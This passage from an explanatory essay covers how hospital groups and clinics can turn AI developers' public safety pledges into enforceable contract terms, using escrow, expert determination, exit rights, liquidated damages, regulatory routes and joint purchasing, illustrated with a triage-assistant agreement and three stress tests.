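| OpenAI would add certain safeguards to models with high cyber capability | It released GPT-5.3-Codex with measures that it acknowledged might fall short | Disputed, because OpenAI called its own wording ambiguous |
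| Anthropic would define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third | It changed the policy in October 2024 and released a third-level model in May 2025 without the promised detail | Revision, according to Anthropic |
| Anthropic would pause if its safeguards were inadequate | It removed the promise in February 2026 | Revision |

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, but accepts that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself. A deployer that relied on Anthropic's promise to pause would have lost that promise without any breach by Anthropic.

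California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. According to Gallagher, Anthropic complies through a separate and much thinner document, so changing the Responsible Scaling Policy would probably not break that law.

### Putting a pledge in the contract

If a developer changes a public pledge, a deployer usually has no recourse unless its contract includes the pledge. OpenAI's business terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, supersede "all prior or contemporaneous agreements, communications and understandings" on the same subject. A customer that signs such a clause will struggle to argue that an earlier blog post was part of the deal. It might have a misrepresentation claim if the developer lied about a fact, such as having tested the model, but not if the developer honestly announced a plan and later changed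 it.

The hospital group could attach a dated copy of the developer's safety policy to the contract. OpenAI has accepted a fixed version of its policies in terms for US government buyers. Later material changes to those policies don't bind a buyer unless it agrees to them or the law requires them. These terms cover rules that the customer must follow, but similar wording could prevent later policy changes from altering the developer's promises.

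To enforce the attached policy, the group would have to prove that the developer didn't follow it and that this caused a loss. Attaching a policy does not make its non-binding goals binding. The contract must also bar the developer from revising the attached copy, and include a clause that gives the contract priority over the developer's other terms. Otherwise an update could cancel the promise, because OpenAI's service terms override the customer's agreement where the two conflict.

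A right to leave is easier to enforce, because the group only has to prove that the agreed event happened. A 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement lets a customer leave if an update materially reduces what the service can do. The customer has five business days to decide and must give 30 days' notice. A hospital could hardly test a replacement in five days. The clause also wouldn't apply if the developer abandoned a safety promise without changing the product, so the contract would have to name that event separately.

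Leaving also costs money, and it is hard to prove how much a hospital lost because a developer did less safety testing. The contract can avoid this difficulty by fixing the damages in advance. US courts generally enforce the agreed sum if it was a reasonable estimate of a loss that would be hard to measure, but not if it is a penalty. If testing a replacement model costs the group $30,000, a payment of that amount should be enforceable, but a payment of $1 million probably would not be. The $40,000 payment in the earlier example, for concealing the problem with notes in two languages, is also defensible because not knowing about that problem cost the hospital about $30,000 a year.

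### Money set aside, outside claimants and experts

A developer can back its promises before anything goes wrong by putting money in escrow, where a neutral party holds it, or by buying a bond from a company that promises to pay if the developer doesn't. Whoever claims the money must then meet the conditions for release, such as producing an expert's decision. If a clause is badly drafted, the money can stay frozen while the two sides argue.

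Setting aside the full amount for every customer would be very expensive. If the developer loses 4% a year on money it locks away, a separate $1.25 million deposit for each hospital group would cost it $50,000 a year per group. Even if it honoured every claim, it would pay out an average of only $12,500 a year per group. A shared fund of $25 million for 1,000 deployers, the same size as the reserve in the earlier example, would cost $1,000 a year per deployer, but a single defect that affected all of them would exhaust it.

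Contracts can also give rights to outsiders. For example, the triage start-up's contract with the developer could name the clinics as beneficiaries, so that a clinic could claim from the developer if the start-up went bankrupt. The clinic would have to show that the contract was meant to benefit it and that the developer broke a promise. The developer could usually raise the same defences against the clinic as against the start-up, such as the liability cap or the start-up's failure to pay. Patients could be beneficiaries too, but few developers would agree to that.

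For technical disputes, the two sides can name an expert in advance and agree to accept the expert's decision. Either side can ask for a decision, and the expert considers only an agreed question, such as how many errors the assistant made on a set of test cases. This can take weeks, while arbitration may take months or years. Expert decisions work badly for disputes about what the contract means. Gallagher notes that in the GPT-5.3-Codex case, no independent body could settle what OpenAI's framework required before the model's release. An expert could have tested the model, but someone with legal authority would still have had to interpret the framework's wording.

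### Regulators and shareholders

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that make deceptive claims, whether or not a customer has a contract. It generally has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable buyers and was important to their decisions. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that in October 2026 the agency confirmed it had subpoenaed both companies in an investigation into possible consumer protection violations. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the subpoenas cover marketing materials as well as safety incidents and safeguards. Eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws the day before. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC investigates possible ChatGPT harms* describes an earlier FTC demand for OpenAI's public statements about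 its products' accuracy and risks.

A subpoena demands evidence and doesn't mean that a company has been found to have done anything wrong. The hospital group could send the FTC evidence, but it could not make the agency bring a case, and it has no right to sue under the FTC Act. Even if the agency won a case, the group might get no money, because in 2021 the Supreme Court took away the agency's main way of obtaining refunds in court. Some state laws let businesses sue for deception themselves. An openly announced revision would be a poor basis for any of these claims, because the original promise may have been honest. A company faces more legal risk if it ignores a safety rule while still advertising it.

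Securities law protects investors, so a hospital can't use it to recover the cost of an accident or a shutdown. Anthropic published the prospectus for its share sale in October 2026. People who buy shares in such a sale can sue over an important false or misleading statement in the prospectus without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. For most later statements, they must also prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the statement caused their loss.

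Anthropic's prospectus would also make such claims harder. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company warned investors it could not guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate. According to the National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*, regulators may ask a company to support its statements about its business before it lists its shares. This may discourage exaggeration, but it also gives lawyers a reason to replace firm safety promises with vague goals.

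### An agreement for the triage desk

The hospital group could combine the more useful of these terms in one agreement. In the table, "the fund" means the shared $25 million fund, and the outside tester adds simulated patients for whom the assistant's rankings contain deliberate errors.

| Promise | Trigger | Proof | Remedy | Who pays | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital group has a nurse review every ranking | Nurses correct fewer than 80 of 100 deliberate errors, or skip a review | Outside tester's quarterly results and review logs | No accident cover until the group passes a new test, or for a patient whose review it skipped | Group bears its own loss | Expert |
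| Hospital group leaves filters on and reports incidents within 72 hours | A filter is off or a report is late | Record of settings and dated reports | No cover for accidents to which this contributed | Group bears its own loss | Expert |
| Hospital group accepts safety withdrawals and practises its fallback twice a year | It misses a drill | Dated drill records | No outage payment | Group bears its own loss | Expert |
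| Developer covers accidents | A wrong ranking contributes to an injury | The assistant's records, and a judgment or reasonable settlement | The group's loss, up to $1.25 million | Developer, or the fund if it can't pay | Expert on the ranking, arbitrator on the rest |
| Developer compensates for outages and gives same-day warning where the law allows | The model is off for more than a day, for any reason | Service records | $40,000, including refunded fees | Developer, or the fund if it can't pay | Expert |
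| Developer keeps named promises in the attached safety policy | It breaks or removes one | The attached policy and the developer's records | Right to leave with a refund, plus $30,000 | Developer | Arbitrator |
| Developer discloses known failures | It leaves one out of its documents | Dated test records | $40,000 and the right to leave with a refund | Developer | Expert |

With an 80% chance of payment, the $1.25 million cap is just enough to make the nurse reviews worthwhile for the group under the earlier acceptance rule. The other promises cost the group little because the drills pay for themselves and standard terms already let the developer suspend the service. The outage payment stays below the roughly $60,000 at which a developer in the earlier example would do better to leave a dangerous model on.

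The agreement names particular promises because people can disagree about whether a whole policy has become weaker. Williams and Freund, for example, disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but later saw it more favourably. An arbitrator could much more easily decide whether a developer had stopped testing each new version before release. The developer could still change its policy, and would pay $3 million if it owed money to all 100 customers. That would cover the customers' testing costs, but it probably wouldn't stop a developer that feared losing a race with its competitors.

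### Three tests of the agreement

For the first test, suppose the developer finds a dangerous flaw in its model, warns the group and switches the model off for 20 days. Nurses sort patients unaided until the group's tested second model is running. Because the group has practised this, it loses $500,000 instead of $2 million. The developer owes $40,000 whether it acted on its own or under a government order, so the two sides have no reason to argue about the cause. The payment is easy to enforce, but it covers only 8% of the loss. The group would have to insure against the rest or bear it.

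In the second test, the two sides disagree about a breach. The assistant ranks a patient with a heart attack as non-urgent, the nurse accepts the ranking after four seconds, and the patient dies. The accident costs the group $5 million. The developer refuses to pay, arguing that four seconds was too short for a real review. Nurses had corrected 88 of 100 errors in their latest test. The agreement could treat a pass on that test as proof of review unless the developer shows that the nurse did not look at this patient's notes. The expert checks the computer records, finds that the nurse had opened the notes, and decides for the group within 30 days.

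Without that rule, the group might have to prove what the nurse was thinking. If disputes like this cut its chance of being paid from 80% to 50%, it would need a cap of $2 million. Even after winning, the group has to pay the other $3.75 million from its malpractice insurance or its own funds. If the developer argued instead that the contract did not cover this type of patient, an arbitrator would decide the case, which would take longer.

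The third test is the developer's insolvency. The group's claim would normally rank with those of other unsecured creditors, behind lenders that hold security over the developer's assets. The fund could pay the full $1.25 million if only a few deployers had claims, but it could not keep the model running. US bankruptcy law also often prevents a customer from ending a contract because the supplier has gone bankrupt, even if the contract allows it. The group should therefore base its right to leave on an event such as a long outage, and keep its second model ready.

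The largest developers could probably pay this kind of claim today. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. If all 1,000 deployers claimed $1.25 million at once, the bill would be about 1% of that. But the National Law Review puts Anthropic's contractual obligations at $895.4 billion, and NDTV Profit reports that the company itself warned that slower growth could strain its finances. A start-up that resells the model is much more likely to fail, so a clinic that buys from one has a greater need for the fund and for a direct claim against the developer.

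### Joint purchasing

A clinic that pays $20,000 a year for triage software cannot negotiate an agreement like this alone. If the legal work costs $300,000, that is 15 times what the clinic pays for the software each year, but 1,000 clinics buying together would pay only $300 each. US hospitals already buy many supplies through purchasing groups. Similarly, many government agencies can use one set of terms negotiated with OpenAI.

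Joint purchasing would not give the clinics much bargaining power over a large developer. Together they would spend $20 million a year, while Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to thezvi. They might do better to let a large hospital chain or a government negotiate first and then ask for the same terms. Anthropic's biggest customers can credibly threaten to leave. According to NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom*, two customers provided nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, and many of its large clients have no long-term contracts.

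Antitrust law limits how far buyers may cooperate. US guidance for health care from 1996 treated joint purchasing as normally safe if the group accounted for less than 35% of the product's sales in its market and the product cost each competing member less than 20% of its revenue. The agencies withdrew that guidance in 2023, so a group below those limits no longer has a formal assurance, but the clinics would still be far below both.

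The clinics are more likely to get into legal trouble over agreements among themselves. Competing clinics should not use the group to share their prices or staff wages, and a joint refusal to deal with any developer that rejects their terms could be an illegal boycott. It would be safer for an independent negotiator to obtain an offer that each clinic can accept or decline. This would weaken the group's threat to walk away, but it would still save the clinics most of the legal costs.

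The clinics also need to watch who pays the negotiator. Suppliers often pay the fees of US health-care purchasing groups, which gives the groups a reason to bargain less hard with them. Charging each clinic a small fee instead would avoid this.

The negotiator should also seek terms from at least two developers, so one flaw is less likely to affect every clinic at once and each clinic has a tested alternative if its first choice fails.
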